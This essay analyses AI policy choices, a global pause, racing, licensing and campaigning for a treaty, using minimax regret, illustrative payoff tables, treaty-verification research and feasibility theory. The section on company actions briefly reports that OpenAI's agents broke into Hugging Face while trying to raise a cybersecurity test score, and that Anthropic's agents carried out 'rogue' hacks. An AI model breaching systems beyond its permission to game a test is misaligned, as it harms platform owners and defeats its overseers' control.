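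The researchers conclude that regret aversion leads to faster emissions cuts than maximising expected welfare. Their evidence is that the path that maximises average welfare, with all 100 models equally likely, reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path. But this comparison changes the available paths as well as the rule. The optimiser could choose any permitted path when maximising average welfare, while the minimax-regret path had to be one of the 100 candidates.

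The study's figures suggest that the menu matters a great deal. The researchers also selected the candidate with the smallest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. But on a given menu, ranking by average regret is the same as ranking by average welfare with equal probabilities, so the thirty-year difference between these two choices must come from which paths were eligible, not from regret aversion. Among the same 100 candidates, focusing on the worst-case regret instead of the average mainly brings forward the removal of carbon dioxide after 2050.

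Adding another permitted path to the 100 candidates would not change their order, because each benchmark is already the best result that any permitted path can achieve in that scenario. The ranking depends on which paths the researchers permit. They do not let annual emissions fall by more than 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from one year to the next, and they limit how much carbon dioxide the world can remove from the air. These limits account for how fast economies and technology can change, but not for whether governments would agree to the cuts.

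The benchmark is politically idealised because it is the result a single planner would achieve by setting emissions for the whole world, with full compliance for almost three centuries. The July 2026 study uses full cooperation, which Cai describes as one of two extremes that can help policymakers. The other is complete non-cooperation, in which each region considers only its own welfare.

Every path in the study assumes the same global planner, so the ranking is consistent as a comparison of global paths. It would be misleading if one country measured its own climate policies against the same benchmarks. Worldwide cuts would probably outperform anything the country could do alone by the widest margin in the scenarios with severe damage. The ranking would then shift towards the national policy that does best in those scenarios, just as using a perfect AI pause as a benchmark shifts the ranking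 of AI policies towards a domestic slowdown.

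## How far are real AI pauses and treaties from the ideal versions?

Every AI pause tried so far has covered a single company, and no treaty yet limits how capable AI systems may be. Draft treaties exist, but inspectors would probably miss some hidden data centres, and in one model cheating gets harder to deter the longer a pause lasts. A forum essay from February 2026 used minimax regret to argue against pausing, but its conclusion also depends on an idealised option, a perfect victory in the race to build advanced AI.

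### A regret argument against pausing

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* considers a government that can either keep to a global pause or defect by secretly continuing AI development. The government doesn't know whether its rival will defect, or whether a defector would succeed. Success means being first to build superintelligence, AI so capable that competitors can never catch up. The essay assigns success a finite but astronomically large value, V. If other countries catch a defector, they impose sanctions or launch military strikes, which the essay treats as a bounded loss.

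A government that pauses while its rival secretly wins becomes permanently subordinate, so its regret is on the scale of V. A government that defects and fails regrets only the penalty. Defecting therefore has the smaller maximum regret, because V is much larger than the penalty. According to the essay, inspections can't help because a secret programme may look identical to ordinary AI development or safety research until it has won.

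A commenter replied that the winners might be the AIs rather than any country or person. A defector who builds superintelligence may lose control of it, and would then lose along with everyone else. A pause would give people time to improve the odds of keeping control. The essay's author agreed that this makes V a lottery rather than a clear reward, but still thought pausing was the worse choice.

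A table with made-up payoffs shows how much the reply matters. In the last scenario the rival complies, but any government that builds superintelligence loses control of it.

| | Rival cheats | Rival complies | Builder loses control | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 (regret V) | 50 (regret 0) | 50 (regret 0) | V |
| Race | V (regret 0) | 40 (regret 10) | 0 (regret 50) | 50 |
| Benchmark | V | 50 | 50 | |

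Racing ranks first only if V exceeds 50. Without the commenter's scenario, racing's maximum regret would be the 10 points it loses when the rival complies and punishes it, so racing would rank first for any V above 10.

An astronomically large V exceeds either threshold. But a supporter of pausing can use large numbers too. If losing control scores −1,000 instead of 0, racing has a maximum regret of 1,050, and V has to exceed that. The ranking then depends on which of two enormous numbers is larger, and nobody has measured either. The essay similarly concedes in a footnote that its argument is open to dispute if the penalty is a nuclear war.

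The essay also calls pausing "robustly dominated", which is too strong. Pausing does 10 points better than racing when the rival complies, so racing doesn't dominate it. Minimax regret can rank an option last even when it is the best in most scenarios.

### A perfect victory is an idealisation too

When the rival cheats, both countries are racing. The government gets all of V only if it finishes first, before the rival notices and retaliates, keeps control of what it has built, and stays ahead permanently. The essay includes an unknown probability of success, but it makes V so large that any chance of success that can't be ruled out is enough. An analyst who enters V as the payoff of racing leaves out that probability.

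Suppose a government that races against a cheating rival has a one-in-five chance of complete victory, worth 200 points, and otherwise gets nothing. Racing against a cheater is then worth 40 points on average, and pausing ranks first because its maximum regret is 40 points, compared with 50 for racing. If the chance of victory were one in three, racing against a cheater would be worth about 67 points on average, and racing would rank first.

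The evidence on how large that chance is is mixed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Leads that short make a permanent victory look doubtful, although a few months might be decisive if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly. Some legal scholars question the value of winning. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the supposed race with China isn't worth running.

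Overstating the payoff of racing is a different mistake from adding a perfect pause to the menu. A government can race, so checking which options are available would not remove racing, and the analyst needs to correct its payoff instead. The effects on regret also differ. A perfect pause adds regret to every realistic policy, whereas an inflated payoff for racing adds regret to pausing but not to racing, because racing is the benchmark.

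The inflated payoff can still reorder the other policies. Suppose the government could also slow down while keeping some research going, which is worth 20 if the rival cheats, 45 if it complies and 15 if the builder loses control. If racing is worth 30 against a cheating rival, the maximum regrets are 30 for pausing, 35 for slowing down and 50 for racing. If the analyst enters that payoff as 100 instead, the maximum regrets become 100 for pausing, 80 for slowing down and 50 for racing. Racing moves from last to first, but the error matters even to a government that would never race, because slowing down now ranks ahead of pausing.

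Supporters of a pause can make the same mistake if they score a treaty without asking what its inspectors and its other members could deliver.

### What inspectors could find

An ideal agreement would stop dangerous AI systems and allow safe ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a version in which developers must make a convincing case that a system is safe. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so the paper uses a limit on the computing used to train a system as a proxy. Even if everybody complies, a new training method could produce a dangerous system within the limit. The forum essay's author similarly argued that a country wins by reaching a level of capability, not by using a certain amount of computing.

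Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing such a limit into three jobs: watching the chips in known facilities, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding undeclared facilities. They expect the parties could manage the first two. Inspectors can monitor a known facility continuously and, as a last resort, cut its power. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines needed to produce them, so governments could follow new chips from the factory or halt production.

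Undeclared facilities are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Below that size, data centres look more and more like ordinary buildings and are much harder to detect. If a state is actively hiding a facility, the researchers can't rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go unnoticed, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

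Ownership records help narrow the problem. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing a chip's owner doesn't establish its location, and Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones that it could confirm from public sources.

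How much these gaps matter depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give a numerical limit. The strictest of these, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, while two others would set the limit at 10^27. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the stricter limit in about three days and the looser one in about eight years.

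A government enforcing the looser limit would therefore be looking mainly for very large hidden facilities, which it has a fair chance of finding. Under the stricter limit, it would also have to look for facilities much too small for satellites to pick out. A perfect pause combines a strict limit with complete detection, but in a real treaty a stricter limit makes detection harder. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

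These estimates are rough. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and what governments would do after catching someone.

Other research covers more of the problem but has few firm results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers limits on research itself as well as on computing. It lists 28 ways to check compliance, ordered by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the use of underwater data centers to evade verification, which it says nobody had seriously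 investigated.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### How long an agreement could hold

An ideal pause lasts as long as needed, but in Gan's model, a pause between a leading and a trailing country gets harder to sustain every month. The two countries freeze the capabilities of their AI systems but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later a country cheats, the more computing power it has, so it advances faster and the other country has less time to respond.

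Gan assumes that the trailing country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because at first it gets about 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and that source runs out as the gap closes. After both sides had honoured a pause for two years, it would need only 5.74 months. Deterring a secret advance then requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond drops below 6.89 months.

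The terms of the agreement change that date considerably. If the countries also carry out equal amounts of verified safety research, the pause is sustainable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. If the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

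Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's example covers only a little over half of those five years, even if monitoring costs half as much as assumed.

The numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions are generous. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk of letting a rival's inspectors see sensitive facilities. The example also fixes the leader's own window for a decisive secret advance at 12 months, and the deadline comes sooner if that window shrinks too. Even when cooperation is sustainable, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so an agreement could survive in the model, but governments would not necessarily reach one. On the other hand, the deadline results from growth in computing, so a treaty that capped chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues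 would, ought to push it back.

### What companies and governments have tried

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

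Amodei then announced in November that Anthropic had deliberately delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

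The delay to AI progress is probably much shorter than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of a 2 to 3 day delay to dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic has put off one training run but hasn't stopped its research.

Amodei also proposes a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Here are the estimated delays if companies applied these rules throughout the period of rapid progress.

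| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they use modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their similar results only weakly confirm each other.

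Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two, if companies used it to work on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. None of these measures gives companies an extra year. They may still be worthwhile, since Anthropic delayed its training run for security and alignment rather than to hold back the whole field. But an analyst who labelled the six-week delay a "pause" and gave it the payoff of a perfect pause would be crediting it with the benefits of a delay lasting years.

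The most ambitious government proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which was introduced in September 2026 and has not become law. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

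Even if Congress passed the act, it would directly bind only the United States. It would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but until other governments joined, it would resemble a strict domestic slowdown more than a global pause.

Later in September, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies instead signed an accord on safety controls and independent audits. In *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Kanchwala (2026) describes it as voluntary and not legally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The administration has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This is useful, but far less than letting each country's inspectors into the other's data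 centres.

### Could governments reach a strong treaty?

Advocates argue the goal is worth pursuing because weaker measures would not be enough. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States can't slow down for that long alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

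Rivals have reached agreements before. Gan cites the limits on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris climate agreement. Cooperation is easier when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and both would be true of a pause between the two leading AI powers. It also helps that the chip industry is concentrated. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht opposes a pause but accepts that a government could enact one, because AI depends on huge data centres and a complex supply chain that the government could shut down at great cost.

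Leicht expects campaigns for a pause to fail and leave AI politics worse off. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that no single regulator controls the money and expertise behind AI, and that knowledge can't be recalled once it has spread. In its example, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue on rival systems.

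According to the forum essay, a pause also favours reckless countries, because those that care least about safety are the most likely to defect. Even if nobody cheats, a pause can erode the leader's position, because others may catch up while the frontier is frozen. If the deal then collapses, more developers are able to race.

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A regret table should leave out an infeasible pause, but it should include a feasible, undesirable one with low payoffs. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first is a reason to assign low payoffs to a pause that those states evade or never join. It is a weaker reason if they verifiably keep to the pause. A Fudan University analysis of a 2026 Anthropic report describes such a verified pause, in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries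 stop together.

Arguing for a treaty also takes more steps than arguing that superintelligence is dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a draft treaty that would bar all parties from developing superintelligence. The paper objects that the danger is much better supported than the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must enact it now.

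On this evidence, governments could probably build a treaty that detects large violations, though not all violations, but they are not close to agreeing on one. Suppose that, if alignment is hard, a real treaty would be worth 70 points in the worked AI table instead of the perfect pause's 90, because some cheating goes undetected. Suppose also that Leicht is right about the political damage, so a failed attempt would leave the government with 35 points instead of a slowdown's 40. If the attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, it is worth 42 points on average. Using that average as the benchmark leaves licensing, light regulation and slowdown in their original order. Even if success were certain, the benchmark would be 70, below the 75 at which slowdown ties with licensing.

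### A full ranking that nobody has published

A brief search of the research literature and the web found no published minimax-regret ranking of a full set of AI policies. The forum essay compares only two options and gives no numerical payoffs. Writers on AI policy use the term "regret" more loosely. For example, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* encourages companies to publish more about the science behind their models.

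Climate research shows what a full ranking would require. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* uses 100 models assembled from published work. It averages over uncertainty about the numbers within each model and uses regret only for the choice between models, where experts don't agree on probabilities. AI researchers have far fewer models. For instance, both sets of delay estimates for waiting periods come from one group.

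Some people who work on AI governance want to fill this gap with *exploratory modelling*. An analyst generates thousands of possible futures, rather than forecasting the few most likely ones, then tests every policy in all of them and looks for what the futures where a policy fails have in common. This approach, known as Robust Decision Making, doesn't need probabilities. Planners can combine it with signposts, which are events they agree in advance to treat as signals to change policy. One proposal is for an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to their own policies and that would generate tens of thousands of AI scenarios. Secrecy would limit the value of the signposts, because governments that conceal their AI programmes may give no warning until it is almost too late to prepare.

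Idealised options would still distort a regret ranking if the model generated more scenarios, because a perfect pause could set the benchmark in more of them. But the model could make a treaty's uncertainties part of each scenario, including whether rivals sign, how large a facility inspectors would miss, and how long the agreement holds. Seeking a treaty would then score well in some scenarios and badly in others, instead of receiving the payoff of perfect compliance in all of them.

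## How should an analyst decide which options are feasible?

An option belongs on the menu if the decision maker can carry it out, by the date in question, in every scenario. A perfect AI pause fails this test because it depends on other governments. The government can campaign for a pause in every scenario, though whether the campaign succeeds depends on the scenario. If the worked AI example includes the campaign instead of the pause, the minimax-regret calculation no longer includes an action the government cannot take. But the analyst still has to judge whether a scenario in which rivals cooperate is realistic enough to include.

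### Five questions

A *feasibility screen* is a test that decides which options may stay on the menu. For a regret ranking, the analyst can ask five questions in this order:

1. Does the option set the benchmark in any scenario, or rank first?
2. Who would carry it out?
3. Is it an act, or an outcome that also depends on other people?
4. Can the decision maker choose it whichever scenario turns out to be true?
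5. By what date?

The opening question saves work because an option that sets no benchmark needs a feasibility check only if the government might adopt it. With forty options, five scenarios and no ties, the analyst has at most five benchmark-setters and one winner to test. But when one option is removed, another may become a benchmark-setter or the winner. If the perfect pause comes off the AI menu and the costlier version stays, the benchmark in H is still 90. The analyst therefore has to repeat the check until all the benchmark-setters and the winner have passed.

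In "We should pause AI", "we" can mean a company, a country or everyone on Earth. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, note that people who say "we ought to" often have particular other people in mind, and they rule out changing who "we" are partway through an argument. A group counts as a decision maker only if it can decide as a group. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can bring in the harvest, but scattered people with no way to coordinate are not an agent. The world's governments and AI companies have no common procedure for deciding to stop training, so no decision maker has the option of a pause by all of humanity.

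What is feasible also depends on whom the analyst is advising. As Lawford-Smith points out, Kim Jong-un could easily let people leave North Korea, but Australia can't easily take in North Korean immigrants, because he controls whether they can leave. Similarly, a law to slow AI development may be an option for the US government as a whole but not for a president who needs Congress to pass it.

Lawford-Smith uses the example of a gambler betting all her money on black to show that an act can be easy even when its intended result, here doubling her money, is less likely than not. Similarly, a government can choose to sign a treaty, pay inspectors or send negotiators, but it can't choose that every state complies. It may help to ask what officials would do the day after the decision. If the answer is mostly about what officials in other countries would do, the option is an outcome rather than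 an act.

An option can be difficult and still feasible. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, a husband could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, although it would take all his time and resources. Likewise, a domestic slowdown that would be expensive and unpopular remains an option, but the expense lowers its payoffs.

The fourth question arises because the regret formula compares each option with the same alternatives in every scenario. If a government can pause only when its rivals agree, listing the pause as an ordinary option treats it as available even where they refuse. Manski avoids this by letting the menu of options vary between scenarios. But planning to "pause if possible, otherwise license" means assuming that the government can effortlessly learn whether a pause is possible, when in practice it would have to negotiate to find out.

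The date matters because people can acquire abilities. In Lawford-Smith's example, someone who can't speak Portuguese today can enrol in a class today and speak it later. Similarly, a government that can't verify a halt in AI training this year can start paying for inspection technology this year, so the inspection programme belongs on this year's menu even though the halt does not.

### Replacing the pause with a campaign

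Suppose the analyst replaces the perfect pause with a policy of campaigning for a pause and preparing for it. The government proposes an agreement, develops inspection methods and plans how to stop large training runs quickly. It can do this whatever other countries decide. Whether they cooperate becomes part of the scenario, so H, where alignment is hard, splits into a cooperative and an uncooperative version. Light regulation, licensing and slowdown score the same in both versions because none of them relies on an agreement. The payoffs are again made up, and regrets are in brackets.

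| | H, rivals cooperate | H, rivals refuse | M | S | Maximum regret | Without the cooperative scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 10 (70) | 10 (30) | 90 (0) | 80 (0) | 70 | 30 |
| Licensing | 30 (50) | 30 (10) | 75 (15) | 70 (10) | 50 | 15 |
| Domestic slowdown | 40 (40) | 40 (0) | 45 (45) | 50 (30) | 45 | 45 |
| Campaigning | 80 (0) | 25 (15) | 70 (20) | 65 (15) | 20 | 20 |
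| Benchmark | 80 | 40 | 90 | 80 | | |

Campaigning ranks first, with a maximum regret of 20. Its payoff in the cooperative scenario is 80, less than the perfect pause's 90, because negotiating an agreement takes time and some cheating goes undetected. If rivals refuse, the effort is wasted and the payoff is 25, slightly less than licensing's.

Adding campaigning puts slowdown ahead of licensing and light regulation, just as adding the perfect pause did. Minimax regret still depends on the menu of options. But the government can adopt campaigning, unlike the perfect pause, and if it does, the order of the other policies has no practical effect. If campaigning later becomes impossible, the analyst has to recalculate the ranking without it.

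The campaign could also succeed when alignment turns out to be manageable, which would delay useful technology without any benefit. If success in M gave the government 50 points, as the perfect pause does, instead of 70, campaigning's maximum regret would be 40. That is still the smallest of the four, but only 5 points below slowdown's.

The result depends much more on the cooperative scenario. Without it, licensing ranks first with a maximum regret of 15 and campaigning second with 20. Licensing also dominates campaigning, scoring 5 points more in every remaining scenario. Adding the cooperative scenario moves campaigning to first place. Campaigning ranks above licensing whenever its payoff in that scenario exceeds 50, so the agreement doesn't have to be very good.

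Someone who thinks a global pause is unrealistic can now make the same objection to the cooperative scenario. The question of feasibility has moved from the list of options to the list of scenarios. This is still an improvement, because the question is now how other governments would respond, and past treaties and research on what inspectors could detect provide some evidence on that. The table also shows what the government loses if the campaign fails, which it did not show when the option was a perfect pause.

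Decision theory offers little help with choosing scenarios. Dominitz and Manski write that abstract theory has treated the choice as entirely subjective. They want the list of scenarios to be realistic, because a list that is too short makes some options look dominated when they aren't, and one that is too long makes some dominated options look undominated. Campaigning could be an example of either mistake. They admit that this requirement is still vague, because it depends on what "realistic" means.

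### What philosophers mean by "feasible"

The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a historical context. They propose two tests, which Hamlin quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). An outcome passes the yes-or-no test only if the agent's action to bring it about doesn't conflict with any *hard constraint*, one that nobody can breach, such as a law of logic or physics. The graded test measures how probable it is that agents would bring about an outcome if they tried, given the *soft constraints*, which make success less likely without ruling it out. Lawford-Smith's main examples of soft constraints are economic systems, political institutions and culture. She also counts some temporary limits as hard, including the absolute limit of a budget or workforce.

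In Lawford-Smith's version of the yes-or-no test, an outcome O is feasible if some available action A gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0

The perfect pause would probably pass the yes-or-no test, because no law of nature prevents every AI developer from stopping on the same day, and a diplomatic campaign gives this some tiny chance of happening. But an analyst who therefore entered 90 points for it would get the distorted ranking again. The test shows that an outcome is possible, whereas the entries in a regret table should show what each act would achieve. Lawford-Smith thinks the yes-or-no test should be weak, because nobody should rule out very good outcomes without being fairly sure they are unattainable, but she accepts that a weak test is unlikely to rule out much. She prefers the graded version, in which the feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the best available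 action.

Brennan and Southwood define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success if the agent tries. They include the condition about trying because of cases like a father so lazy that he will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game. Going is still feasible for him, since he would get there if he tried. Successful brain surgery is infeasible for a person with no medical training, who would fail however hard he tried.

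A government can't call a domestic slowdown infeasible just because its ministers don't want one. But Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint, so a rival government's reluctance makes a joint pause less feasible.

*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that assuming an attempt leaves out whatever keeps people from trying, which many ordinary judgments about feasibility take into account. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, replies in effect that people use the word "feasible" for several purposes. Deciding whom to blame requires knowing whether someone would have succeeded by trying, while planning requires knowing the actual chance of success, including the chance that anyone tries. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The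 voters could vote for abolition out of concern for human dignity, and may deserve blame if they don't, but the activists should base their plans on what the voters actually care about.

A regret table needs both ideas. The menu should include whatever the decision maker would manage to do if it tried, while the payoffs and scenarios should reflect how everyone else is likely to behave. For a government, everyone else includes its own successors. Carey accepts that people can sensibly predict their own wavering, and an elected government that announces a ten-year slowdown has good reason to expect that a later one may repeal it. Its menu should therefore include starting a slowdown, rather than completing one, and some scenarios should include the repeal.

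The accounts based on success if tried also bring probability back into a method that planners chose so they wouldn't need it. Brennan and Southwood don't say what counts as a reasonable probability. If an analyst includes the perfect pause at full value once its chance of success passes some threshold, a slight change in the estimate of that chance can move the benchmark in H from 40 to 90.

The analyst could instead use the probability to average campaigning's payoff. If q is the chance that rivals cooperate, campaigning is worth 25 + 55q in an undivided H. It ranks above licensing only if q is more than about 45 per cent. At the 5 to 20 per cent reported for Plan A, licensing would stay first. But if cooperation is a separate scenario, campaigning ranks first however small q is.

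A planner therefore can't avoid judging how likely cooperation is. Leaving the scenario out treats its chance as zero, and including it can make the decision depend on a remote possibility. Comparing expected payoffs gives a rough check. Campaigning beats licensing by 50 points in the cooperative scenario, where alignment is hard and rivals cooperate, and trails it by 5 in every other scenario. Campaigning therefore has the higher expected payoff if the cooperative scenario has more than a one-in-eleven chance. Planners who think the chance is well below that should be wary of a ranking that depends on this scenario.

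### How the British Treasury screens options

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies and projects, describes a screening process in regular use. Officials first make a longlist of options that might feasibly meet their objectives. They then reduce it to a shortlist of about five before estimating costs and benefits in detail.

An option should not reach the shortlist unless it meets the objectives and five *critical success factors*. It has to fit with other government policies, offer value for money, be within suppliers' capacity, be affordable, and have robust delivery arrangements. Officials can add constraints such as legal requirements, social acceptability and timing. They also have to consider *dependencies*, which are things an option needs to succeed but that are outside its direct control. HM Treasury's examples include a housing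 development that needs better transport. Foreign governments' compliance with an AI pause also fits the definition well.

These tests suit HM Treasury's own method better than they suit minimax regret. Several of them concern merit rather than feasibility, so officials may drop an option for poor value for money even if they could easily carry it out. Dropping it doesn't change the figures for the remaining options in the cost-benefit analysis that HM Treasury recommends for the shortlist, but it can change their figures in a regret table, because the dropped option may have set a benchmark.

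If officials drop domestic slowdown from the original AI menu because it does badly in M and S, the benchmark in H falls from 40 to 30. Light regulation's maximum regret then falls from 30 to 20, while licensing's stays at 15. Licensing still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 5, even though the government could still adopt a slowdown. An analyst who wants to use regret should therefore apply only tests of capacity, affordability, legality and delivery before calculating benchmarks, and should keep feasible options in the table even if they are poor value.

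HM Treasury recommends, but does not require, a workshop in which participants build options from parts. They consider scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding in turn, rating each choice green if it is the best, amber if acceptable and red if it fails. They then combine green and amber choices into complete options. For an AI pause, delivery would probably be the main obstacle, since no existing organisation could enforce one worldwide.

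Actions in packages like these may each be feasible alone but not *co-feasible*, a problem Hamlin describes in which the agent cannot do them all together. A government might have enough AI experts to run a licensing agency or staff a treaty inspectorate, but not both. The workshop rates each choice in light of the green choices already made, but the final options also include amber ones. Nobody may have checked that combination, so the analyst should screen the complete package again.

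The order of the work matters too. The UK government's *Guide to feasibility studies in programmes and projects* recommends an initial study of whether there are viable ways to deliver a change before anyone analyses its costs and benefits in detail. Testing only the options that set benchmarks is quicker, but by then the analyst knows the payoffs and can see which verdict would help a favourite policy. A reasonable compromise is to write down the tests before calculating any payoffs, then apply them only to the options that set benchmarks.

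### Options that look available but are not

Experiments suggest another reason to screen early. In *Rational Choice and the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Seidl and Traub (1996) asked 45 people to choose a secretary from 25 applicants, whom a recruitment agency had scored on qualities such as typing and languages. Each person's first choice turned out to be unavailable, and then their second, so they hired their third. About two weeks later, they chose again from nearly the same applicants, now disguised, with their original first choice removed and usually their second as well.

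Only 38 per cent made the same choice as before. Even after allowing for ordinary inconsistency, with an error rate of up to 25 per cent, Seidl and Traub estimate that the unavailable applicants misled 40 to 60 per cent of participants. Their explanation is that people don't want to start again after a long process of elimination, so they fall back on whichever option they eliminated last. An agency that discovers at the end of a study that its preferred AI policy is impossible may do the same.

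Telling people in advance that an option is unavailable may not stop it from influencing their choice. Guney and Richter (2015), in *An Experiment on Aspiration-Based Choice*, offered people bundles of goods, such as chocolate bars and folders, and marked some bundles as unavailable. People were more likely to change their choice among the available bundles when the added unavailable bundle was the one they would have liked best than when it was one they liked less. They also tended to move towards the available bundle they considered most similar to the unavailable favourite.

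A report that shows a perfect pause beside the realistic options could therefore push readers towards a domestic slowdown, the realistic policy most like it, even if the analyst has calculated every regret correctly. Choosing chocolate and folders is very different from choosing AI policy, so the effect on governments may be smaller. Still, it would be sensible to present the ranking before showing how far the realistic policies fall short of a perfect pause. Guney and Richter also note that policy makers could deliberately introduce unavailable options to influence a choice.

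In *Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives*, Farquhar and Pratkanis argue for considering unavailable options openly, because they can show where the limits of a problem lie and help people think of new options. For example, an analyst would probably think of campaigning for a pause only after asking why the pause itself was infeasible.

### Which mistake costs more?

An analyst can err by including an infeasible option or by excluding a bold one that the government could have carried out. In the AI example, treating the perfect pause as available leads the government to choose slowdown over licensing. Compared with licensing, slowdown scores 10 points more if alignment is hard, but 30 less in M and 20 less in S. Excluding campaigning leads the government to choose licensing, which scores 50 points less than campaigning if rivals would have cooperated and 5 more otherwise.

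If the analyst includes a campaign that turns out to be hopeless, the loss is only those 5 points. With these payoffs, the analyst should be lenient about which acts to include but strict in assigning their payoffs.

The 5 points may be too low, because failed campaigns can provoke a political backlash. A campaign can also appear to succeed and then fail. Suppose the analyst adds a third version of H, in which rivals sign an agreement and then cheat. Campaigning now has a payoff of 0, and the other policies' payoffs stay the same. Campaigning's maximum regret doubles to 40, only 5 points below slowdown's. If its payoff were −10, slowdown would rank first. An analyst who includes a scenario because it makes a bold policy look good should therefore include an equally plausible one in which that policy goes badly.

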